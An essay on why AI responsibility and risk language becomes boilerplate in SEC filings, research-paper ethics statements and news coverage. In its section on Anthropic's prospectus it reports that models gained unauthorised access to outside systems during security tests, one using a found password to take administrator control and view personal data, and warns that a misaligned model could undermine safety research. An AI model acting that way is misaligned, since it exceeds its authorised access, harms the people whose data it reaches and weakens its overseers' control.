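Suppose a company sells an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and a newspaper shows that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The share price drops by 20%, and shareholders sue for fraud. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material, and that they lost money as a result. Their lawyers therefore search the company's old filings for a statement they can use.

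A company might write in a filing, "We expect sales of the tool to double next year." The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements like this one if they label them as forward-looking and include "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important reasons why results might differ. A warning that the tool might discriminate, and that customers might then leave, therefore helps protect the company from lawsuits if sales fall short of the forecast. The warning is supposed to be specific, and judges have refused protection to companies whose cautions would have suited any business.

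Almost nothing can disprove a warning that something "may" happen, but a court can still find the warning misleading if the thing has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company had told them that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, even though Google's staff had already found a software bug that exposed the private data of users of its social network. The same court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook two years later.

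Judges often describe statements such as "We are committed to fair and responsible AI" as "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard won a case of this kind in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after an investigation found breaches of the company's ethics code, and shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. The judges held that the code described aspirations and didn't imply that everyone at the company always met them.

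The shareholders would have a much stronger case if the company had written, "An outside auditor tests every version of the tool before we sell it." That sentence states a present fact, and it would be false if one version went on sale untested. In 2012 a federal judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the mining company Massey Energy to proceed, two years after an explosion killed 29 of its miners. The shareholders could point to accident rates that Massey had published, which they said were wrong.

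A dated promise, such as "By 31 March 2027 an outside auditor will test Model X", is harder to classify. It describes a plan, so the safe harbour can cover it if the company adds proper cautions. A lawyer who deletes every dated promise may therefore be overcautious. But the safe harbour applies only to certain private lawsuits by investors. It doesn't stop regulators from bringing a case or protect the company from embarrassment if it misses a published deadline.

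These incentives would explain why a filing contains many warnings, some values and few commitments. They don't fully explain why the warnings sound alike, since the law gives more protection to specific ones. The warnings probably sound alike because leaving one out can lose a company a lawsuit, while including an unnecessary one does almost no harm. A drafter (or a language model helping one) also has good reason to start from a competitor's wording, particularly if it has already been through SEC review. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". Interviews with drafters would be better evidence.

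Since 2020, SEC rules have discouraged companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Companies that list them anyway must put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". The SEC's description of these risks is very close to the first condition for generic responsibility language. The SEC has no similar rule for general statements about values.

### The Goldman Sachs case

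The US Supreme Court considered generic ethical statements in *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Between 2006 and 2010, the bank told investors that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC sued, alleging that Goldman had sold clients an investment tied to mortgages without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell about 13% that day, and the bank later paid $550 million to settle.

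The shareholders, led by the pension fund for Arkansas teachers, claimed that Goldman's reassuring statements had kept its share price from falling, not that they had pushed it up. They argued that investors would have sold if they had known how Goldman really handled conflicts of interest.

Shareholders who sue as a group usually depend on a legal presumption that anyone who bought at the market price relied indirectly on the company's public statements, because the price in an efficient market reflects them. The company can defeat the presumption by proving that the statements had no effect on the price. Goldman tried to prove this by arguing that its statements about integrity were too general to influence any investor. It also pointed to 36 earlier dates on which news reports about its conflicts of interest had appeared without a drop in the price.

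The Supreme Court ruled that before judges let a group lawsuit go ahead, they must consider how generic a statement is as evidence of whether it affected the share price. The justices were especially doubtful about cases in which the original statement is general and the later bad news is specific. In their example, a company expresses faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. The price may drop sharply after the earnings report, but a judge can infer little from that drop about the effect of the earlier statement. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Goldman's statements had affected the price. In 2023 the appeals court in New York decided that they had not, and the group lawsuit ended.

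This gives a company a reason to keep its ethical statements general. If it is sued over "We develop AI responsibly", it can argue that investors ignored the sentence, even though it was written to win people's trust. But the case isn't good evidence that investors do ignore such statements. The 36 quiet dates suggest that news about conflicts didn't move the price until the SEC sued, but nobody could observe what the price would have been without the statements.

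### How common AI warnings have become

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected more than 30,000 10-K filings by over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found about 110,000 matches. In a random check of 385 matches, only two had nothing to do with AI.

The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 filings to 43% in 2024 filings, with most of the increase after 2022. The share mentioning it in their business descriptions grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while only 7% mentioned it as part of their business but not as a risk.

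Some of the 26% were probably copying a fashionable warning, but a company can be at risk from AI that it doesn't use. The researchers' sample of these companies includes a helium producer, whose staff could receive a convincing fake invoice written by a chatbot. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's scrutiny of exaggerated AI claims may have made companies more willing to describe AI as a risk than as part of their business, but didn't test this.

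Larger companies are more likely to include an AI warning. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The 2024 figure was 58%, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). The Conference Board's 2026 update, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the share at 83%.

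The two series agree more closely than they first appear to. The Conference Board labels filings by the year companies made them, and most filings made in 2025 cover 2024, so its 72% is best compared with the 43% for all companies. Part of the remaining gap exists because the SEC doesn't require smaller companies to fill in Item 1A. The Conference Board also defines AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation.

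Neither series measures how much companies wrote. A bank with three pages on its lending software and a retailer with half a sentence about hackers each count once.

### What the warnings contain

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 filings for 2024 to find out what companies were warning about. The filings came from the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just started to mention AI as a risk but didn't mention it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

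Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, such as new regulations, lawsuits, the cost of keeping up and the danger of falling behind. They also mentioned some risks to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy. The Conference Board found instead that reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38% of S&P 500 companies in 2025. Some of that difference is probably due to labelling. The invented warning at the start of this section covers bias, reputation and liability, so a researcher who had to choose one label could defend any of the three.

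The sample contained no disclosures about:

- dangerous capabilities of AI
- AI's environmental harm
- people losing their livelihoods to AI
- the risks of many AI systems interacting
- AI-generated material polluting the supply of information

The companies may still have known and cared about these problems. A risk factor has to be material to the company's own investors, and a company may not expect to pay for environmental damage to which thousands of others also contribute. Fifty companies is also a small sample, and another fifty could have included an exception. Still, the ten technology companies included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which were building advanced AI at the time.

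Those ten companies tended to attribute harm to others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely mentioned their own part in developing the systems. When they discussed technical flaws, they were usually vague. Meta's warning that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", for example, could apply to almost any technology at almost any company.

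Some companies were more informative. The consulting company Cognizant wrote that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias requires significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. Cognizant still gave no figure or date, but it told investors what it would spend money on and why.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that broad boilerplate is common in all three groups of companies, but acknowledge that they had no systematic method for measuring how common it is. Their conclusion is a judgement based on careful reading, so it can't support a claim such as "most AI warnings are boilerplate". Counting repeated phrases, as accountants do with annual reports, could provide a figure. The researchers have published a free tool for extracting AI sentences from filings, so most of the preparation is already done.

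### What the SEC has punished

The SEC told companies several times in 2024 that it wanted better AI disclosures. Gary Gensler, its chair at the time, warned them against AI washing. Erik Gerding, who ran the division that reviews company filings, said reviewers would look at whether a company clearly defines what it means by AI, describes its own risks instead of using boilerplate, and has a reasonable basis for any claims about its AI.

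The SEC's penalties have been for inaccurate claims about AI. In March 2024 it penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in its machine-learning system when it didn't. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for human order-takers, but people still helped with most orders.

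Each of these cases depended on a fact that investigators could establish, such as whether the software used client data or who was taking the orders. None concerned a company that called itself responsible but behaved irresponsibly. A company worried about an SEC investigation would therefore check its claims about what its AI can do, but could leave its statements about values unchanged. The warnings against boilerplate have been enforced less, since a company with generic but accurate risk factors hasn't deceived anyone.

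### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. The filing's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They filled 93 of 335 pages, while those of its rival SpaceX filled 38 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

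The length of a company's risk factors is a poor guide to their candour. The second-longest set in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from a quantum computing company. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though with parts that matter. Anthropic's warnings are more unusual in content than in length. The company told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that AI systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention. It also covered job losses and the environmental controversy over data centres, and so addressed at least three of the five subjects missing from the 50 filings for 2024.

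Any leading AI developer could have signed the dramatic statement about risks to humanity, but other passages could only have come from Anthropic. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning about the company's own research. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developers intend, could undermine that work.

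Anthropic had strong legal reasons to be specific. The 1995 safe harbour doesn't cover first-time share offerings. A company can also be liable for a material misstatement in its offering documents even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone, unlike in the fraud claims that shareholders usually bring over a 10-K. Once the security incidents had happened, a warning that models "may" one day break into other people's systems could have misled investors in the same way as Alphabet's risk factors. So it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's candour comes from its culture and how much from its lawyers. Another AI developer's prospectus, written under the same rules, would be a fairer comparison than 10-K filings from two years earlier.

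A week later, Anthropic added a warning with a defined threshold. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a further amendment that it had met the definition. Very few warnings in company filings are specific enough for readers to learn that the event has happened. An outsider would have had trouble checking Anthropic's claim, though, because the company based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

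Critics disagree about what is wrong with the filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage Ortutay quotes fits that description. It attributes the danger to systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, without identifying who might allow this. This resembles the habit of attributing harm to others that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in large technology companies. The passage about Claude's role in safety research is a clear exception.

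In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the company lists AI's harms only as risks to itself. Anthropic warns, for example, that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti keeps a register of harms that AI has already caused, and notes that the filing mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The description is fair, but the criticism applies mainly to the form, which exists to inform investors. Chakravorti therefore proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to everyone else.

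Anthropic's prospectus also contains generic responsibility language. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to "our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The company's stated legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for people's long-term benefit. Almost any AI company could adopt that purpose, and it's hard to think of an event that would prove the company had breached it.

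The purpose does have some legal force. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, but Delaware law gives directors wide discretion as long as they are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. According to the same cover page, a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, a claim that is much easier to check than the stated purpose.

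### Whether standard wording is a fault

The best defence of standard warnings is that companies face many of the same risks. Within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a bank and an airline both had to consider AI-written scams and new European rules. *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape*, a 2026 report by the Conference Board, found that AI warnings also became much more common after 2023 among 350 large European companies. Those companies mostly report under different laws, so US legal incentives can't be the whole explanation. But copying is still possible, because all of them can read American filings and some also sell shares in the United States.

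Standard wording can also help investors compare companies, as Lang and Stice-Lawrence argued, and it saves effort. If lawyers have found a clear and accurate way to explain that AI regulation is uncertain, 7,000 companies have little reason to each write their own version.

However, comparing filings helps only if the text varies with the risk. Suppose one bank uses AI to approve loans and another uses it only to summarise meetings. If both warn that "AI may produce biased results", a reader can't tell from the warnings which bank is more likely to face a discrimination lawsuit. Investors seem to value the missing detail. Hope and colleagues, who devised the specificity count, found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors. This is only a correlation, and companies with more important news may have more details to give.

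Experience with cybersecurity suggests that asking companies to write more isn't enough. Companies lengthened their warnings after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risks, but researchers disagree about whether the warnings improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require companies to describe how they manage cyber risks and who oversees the work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, especially for companies that develop it. If every bank had to report which decisions its AI makes and who can overrule them, investors could compare the answers, and few banks could copy theirs from a competitor.

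## How required ethics statements in research papers became formulas

Since 2020, many researchers have written about the dangers of AI because a conference requires it, just as the SEC requires it in annual reports. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which can reject papers that break their submission rules. USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, made ethics sections compulsory for 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section.

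Leaving out a required ethics statement is risky, but a dull one has almost no consequences for its author. Authors tend to write the statement last, with little time and little training in ethics, and reviewers have few reasons to reward a good one, so a stock answer is the easiest way to comply. This explanation fits most of the evidence, though some of the research behind it treats short answers as bad answers, which isn't always fair.

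### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, so it cost no space. But the rule arrived when much of the research was already well advanced, and the official instructions were only a few sentences long. The organisers also promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. (They did reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, which left authors unsure how much the statement mattered.)

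*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. The paper also cites a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half less than one. The survey had only 50 respondents, so these proportions are rough.

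NeurIPS allowed authors to write that a statement was not applicable to their work, and about 10% of papers opted out in this way. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
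| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which were opt-outs. They found 74 of these ambiguous. The overall opt-out rate would be about 7% if none of the ambiguous statements counted as opt-outs and about 11% if all of them did, so the 10% figure is fairly reliable.

It's less clear how many of the remaining 90% contained anything substantive. A 61-word statement can be as empty as the shortest in the collection, "Not applicable", and the study didn't count repeated wording. The average length doesn't show how many did either, because the organisers had pointed authors to a paper with a 191-word statement as an example, and authors may have thought a single paragraph was expected.

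*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) categorizes how 300 of the statements describe consequences. Some listed only benefits. Others added a brief caveat at the end, such as "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Some said that a malicious person could misuse the work, or that it created no new danger because it only improved an existing method. Any of these remarks may be true, but the one about military activities would fit every paper on reinforcement learning.

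Some authors used a sentence that NeurIPS had supplied for theoretical work: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." They could take the wording from the conference without copying other papers, whereas organisations publishing AI principles may have imitated one another.

Most statements also lacked detail. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 193 of the 300 mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 31 mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually only to distinguish immediate effects from later ones. Even a thoughtful impact statement would do badly on the five-part test for commitments because it is mostly a forecast, but it can still name the people at risk and explain how they would be harmed.

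### The checklist and the ethics reviewers

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced the compulsory ethics section with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors had to indicate whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, but they could leave the discussion out. The organisers also gave themselves the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

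Many authors took the option of writing no statement. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found statements in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%. Ashurst and colleagues counted 1,713 papers that attempted one in 2020.

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 voluntary statements. In 26, the researchers proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and in five they had put one into practice. In 33 statements the danger came from malicious users, and in 41 it came from using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Researchers often left the solution to others. Some told practitioners to take "care", some pointed out that their whole subfield had the same problem, and some recommended further research. This is partly reasonable, since someone who improves a general method for grouping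 data can't foresee every use of it, but it produces sentences that could appear in almost any paper.

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. NeurIPS commissioned these reviews when an ordinary reviewer raised an ethical concern. Ethics reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in 64 of the reviews and removing material in only six. One suggested that authors who had omitted an impact statement could add a discussion to their conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". Authors can easily satisfy a request like that with a paragraph. The public reviews may understate how critical ethics reviewers were, however, because the reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, remain private.

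*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ethical criticism changes the research or only the text. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes the papers it rejects along with their reviews. The study used these records to find 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that the authors had later resubmitted elsewhere. In 370 of them (83%), the authors had changed either nothing related to the concern (217 papers) or mainly the wording (153 papers), for example by adding to the discussion of limitations. In the other 76, they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing details that identified people.

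Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. The 83% figure has limits, since some of the flags may have been mistaken and the study doesn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But it suggests that authors who feel pressure over ethics usually respond by changing the text, if they respond at all.

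NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and a paper can answer one of its questions with a formula and another with specifics. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether research can be reproduced, answers the ethics question by repeating its wording, saying that the authors "reviewed and followed" the conference's code of ethics. On broader impacts, it names particular effects on overworked peer reviewers and on the trust that peer review depends on. The formulaic ethics answer is not a fault, since there may have been nothing else to report.

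### ICML's ready-made sentence

By early 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest conferences, also required an impact statement. ICML provides a default statement that authors may copy word for word if their work has only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning. In it, they state that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

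ICML lets authors use the default text but encourages them to consider whether they have something to discuss, because the text will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. Researchers who had submitted a paper on recognising faces in crowds, for example, would then have to explain why they had seen nothing to highlight. The ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves, but the conference's chairs can in extreme cases.

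In a February 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman joked that the default text is what authors would be thinking anyway: their work matters enormously, but unfortunately they have run out of space. The text is deliberately boilerplate, but it isn't quite generic responsibility language because it expresses no ethical intent.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers have used ICML's default sentence, although a simple search of the conference proceedings would produce one. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the sentence has become the normal answer or appears mostly in theoretical papers, where it makes sense.

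There is a good argument for offering authors a standard sentence that lets them opt out openly. If a paper proves that a known algorithm needs slightly fewer steps than people had thought, a page of speculation about its effects on society would waste the reader's time, and ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines don't require authors to fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Readers who recognise the standard sentence can skip it. But an author with a serious risk to discuss can use the same sentence, and doing so takes only a few seconds.

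Reviewers are supposed to catch such cases. In 2024 ICML told them to consider guidelines that included effects on society when evaluating papers. The 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, includes a question on whether the authors have addressed the societal impact of their work. This requires a judgement, but a satisfied reviewer can answer "yes" with as little effort as the author put into the statement.

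Ethics statements can also become routine without any official wording. In interviews for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), some security researchers said that an ethics section was part of their standard template for papers. Some also worried that requiring one every time would turn it into boilerplate and make readers value it less.

### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for research on language technology, has its own checklist. After its 2025 EMNLP conference, it published accepted papers' completed checklists, which conferences usually keep private. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected 3,214 of them, containing 73,922 responses.

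The form has 23 questions, and authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable). Five questions introduce a topic, such as whether the authors ran experiments on a computer, and the other 18 ask for details. On the detailed questions, authors should cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and explain why if they answer "no", but "N/A" needs no explanation.

Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were brief or empty. Both figures cover the conference's 1,809 main-track papers, not all 3,214. Jinnath and Zhao treat them as signs that authors comply only superficially.

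The 53% is hard to interpret. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", so an author who answered "no" was admitting that the paper didn't discuss risks, not necessarily claiming that the work was harmless. There were only 223 "no" answers to explain, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% must have chosen "N/A", which left them with nothing to explain. Some will have considered the risks and found none worth mentioning, while others will have clicked the easiest box, and the form gives no way to tell them apart.

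The true share of papers without a proper discussion of risks could also be higher than 53%. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who answered "yes" cited a limitations section that covered only technical matters. They haven't yet checked systematically how often this happens.

The 44.9% figure depends on a word count. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were empty and 721 had between one and ten words. An empty box fails by any standard, but only about a tenth of the explanations were empty. Jinnath and Zhao concede that ten words can be perfectly adequate. One of their examples of an acceptable explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as brief. An author who used a chatbot only to correct grammar can also explain that fully in half a sentence.

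Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" to an introductory question and then "yes" to a detailed question under it, as if they had documented a dataset that they had neither used nor created. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6% for contradictions, without explaining the difference.) The form is partly to blame because it left the detailed questions open after a "no". Jinnath and Zhao recommend closing them.

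They also recommend a minimum word count, which could easily make matters worse. Compare two invented answers to the question about risks:

- "None: this is a proof about grammars, with no data." (ten words)
- "We have carefully considered the potential risks of our work and found none." (thirteen words)

The first gives a reason a reviewer could check, and it would count as brief. The second would pass, though any author could write it about any paper.

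A minimum length would be even less of an obstacle to an author with a language model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had three models write reviews of ICLR papers, using a form that accepted "No ethics review needed" as an answer to the ethics question. Llama's median answer was 23 characters, the length of that phrase, while Qwen's was 1,089. These were reviews rather than authors' statements, but they show how easily a model can fill an ethics box. Hantke and colleagues interviewed security researchers, several of whom expected that too much regulation would lead authors to use language models to write their ethics sections.

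Jinnath and Zhao also suggest refusing empty answers and having reviewers look harder at papers that don't discuss risks. Both seem safer, though the second would give more work to reviewers, who already have little time.

### Optional and compulsory statements in AI music research

If requiring ethics statements makes them formulaic, optional statements should be rarer and better. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines two conferences that publish research on AI and music and have different rules for these statements.

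The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) gave authors an optional extra page for ethics at its 2024 conference. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Their statements averaged 169 words, the same average as at NeurIPS in 2020. Six of the 37 only reported that an ethics board had approved the project, and two others avoided the subject. The remaining 29 discussed possible harms, most often copyright infringement (13 papers) and musicians losing work (eight).

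New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), a conference on new instruments and ways of performing, requires papers to include an ethics statement. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, 49 included one. Many of the statements were a single paragraph that kept to the exact wording of the guidelines, and few went beyond funding and participant recruitment.

ISMIR's statements may have been better for reasons other than being optional. The two conferences asked for different things. NIME's guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, so an author who covered only those had done as asked. NIME authors also often discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers. Those who volunteered statements at ISMIR were probably the people who cared most about ethics, and they might have written just as well if statements had been required.

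Barnett and colleagues conclude that authors don't use most ethics statements effectively, but in their own ISMIR count, 29 of the 37 statements discussed harms. The main problem at ISMIR was that 96 papers had no statement. The researchers want music conferences to require a page on ethics, but with good examples and an earlier deadline so that authors don't write it at the last minute.

Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen included an ethics statement, and only two of those raised copyright infringement. They suspect that companies are wary of even mentioning it. About half of the statements stressed that the authors had obtained their data legally. Authors with something to lose may therefore choose safe wording even when they have plenty of time to write, and better instructions wouldn't change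 that.

### The case for keeping the statements

Many researchers did more than the rules required. At NeurIPS in 2020, three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although theorists could easily have opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. In the survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 16% of respondents had asked someone else for help with their statement, and some supporters of the rule considered the thinking it prompted its most valuable part.

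The statements also discuss benefits and harms to society, which papers otherwise tend to leave out. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers, which found that open discussion of these effects was extremely rare. Even mediocre statements can be useful when many are read together, because they show what a field overlooks. In the sample of 300, 72 mentioned bias, while 30 mentioned the environment and 19 mentioned jobs.

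A drawback of requiring ethics statements is the time they take. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, so even an hour on each statement adds up to thousands of hours, many of them spent on papers that carry little risk.

Hullman, who also worked on the studies of the NeurIPS statements, suggests that authors could use the time better by discussing possible harms where they review earlier research and citing experts who have already studied those harms. Most machine-learning researchers have no training in ethics, but they all know how to find and cite relevant work. A reader commented on the post that authors would then copy the same few citations from paper to paper, whatever their quality. That seems likely, since authors readily copied the sentence NeurIPS supplied, but even a copied citation would lead readers to a worked-out argument.

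The same reader asked for evidence that impact statements had ever done anything except pad papers, and suggested excusing a random half of NeurIPS authors from writing one, then comparing the two groups' work a year later. The studies of NeurIPS, EMNLP and the music conferences all examine what authors wrote, so they don't show whether the statements had any effect beyond the page. The experiment would be cheap to run, but someone would first have to decide how to measure the harm from each group's research.

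## How news coverage passes the language on

Responsibility language can get into news stories about AI from the companies that journalists quote. Reporters also sometimes add a line of their own, though no rule requires them to mention ethics. Researchers have measured how heavily AI coverage relies on companies and how deeply it discusses ethics, but they know much less about whether journalists copy the companies' wording.

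### From press release to story

Suppose a company sells an AI scheduling tool to a hospital and issues a press release in which its chief executive says, "We are committed to developing AI responsibly." A news agency cuts the release to 300 words and keeps the quotation because it's the only one available. Dozens of newspapers and websites pay for the agency's copy, and some publish it unchanged. A reporter at one of them has an hour to improve the story, but that isn't enough time to find a critic who knows the product.

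One press officer's sentence has now appeared in dozens of places, though everyone in this chain may have done their job properly. The chief executive did say it, and outlets subscribe to an agency so that they don't have to report every story themselves.

The reporter may also end with a line like "As AI spreads through health care, experts say hospitals must use it responsibly." This makes a one-sided story seem balanced without another interview, and readers are unlikely to object. The same line would fit at the end of almost any article about AI in medicine.

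It's hard to say how common such endings are, because the main studies of AI coverage classify whole articles or headlines, not last paragraphs. The closest evidence is a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan, Tsai and Cho, which found that most articles on AI "raised general questions about potential ethical concerns" without discussing any particular issue in depth.

### What the content analyses counted

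The best-known study of where AI stories come from, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), predates ChatGPT. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Six times as many articles relied on industry sources as on government sources, and nearly twice as many as on academics.

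Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was meant to solve. Brennen linked the coverage to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism, which would leave fewer reporters able to ask. The study shows who supplied the stories, but not that the articles repeated the companies' ethical phrases. The researchers found that articles often ignored the debates about AI's effects altogether, which means many can't have had even a token closing line about them.

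Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, studied only articles about the ethics of AI. In October 2018 they searched a news database for articles that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" close together, and kept 254. They classified each by tone, issues raised, technologies covered, recommendations and any ethical theory mentioned.

Most of the articles (173) were balanced or neutral in tone, while 55 were critical and 26 were enthusiastic. A third discussed AI only in general, without naming a type such as driverless cars or face recognition. Bias was the most common issue (57 mentions), but only three recommendations dealt specifically with it. The most common recommendation was to develop ethical guidelines, so journalists were often calling for more documents like the dozens of sets of AI principles that organisations were already publishing.

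Ouchchy and colleagues call the coverage realistic but "still shallow", and suspect the writers knew too little about AI or ethics. The gap between 57 and three probably exaggerates the problem, since some writers who called for ethical guidelines or more transparency may have had bias in mind. A news report can also describe a problem well without proposing a solution.

Newer studies cover more articles but address different questions. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 into themes and found an "at times paradoxical" picture of AI. The Pulitzer Center (2025), an American organisation that supports journalism, argues that enthusiasm for AI seldom comes with a practical view of its limits and ethical problems. This need not contradict the balanced tone that Ouchchy and colleagues reported in 2020, because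 they excluded every article that didn't discuss ethics, which is where most of the unqualified enthusiasm would be.

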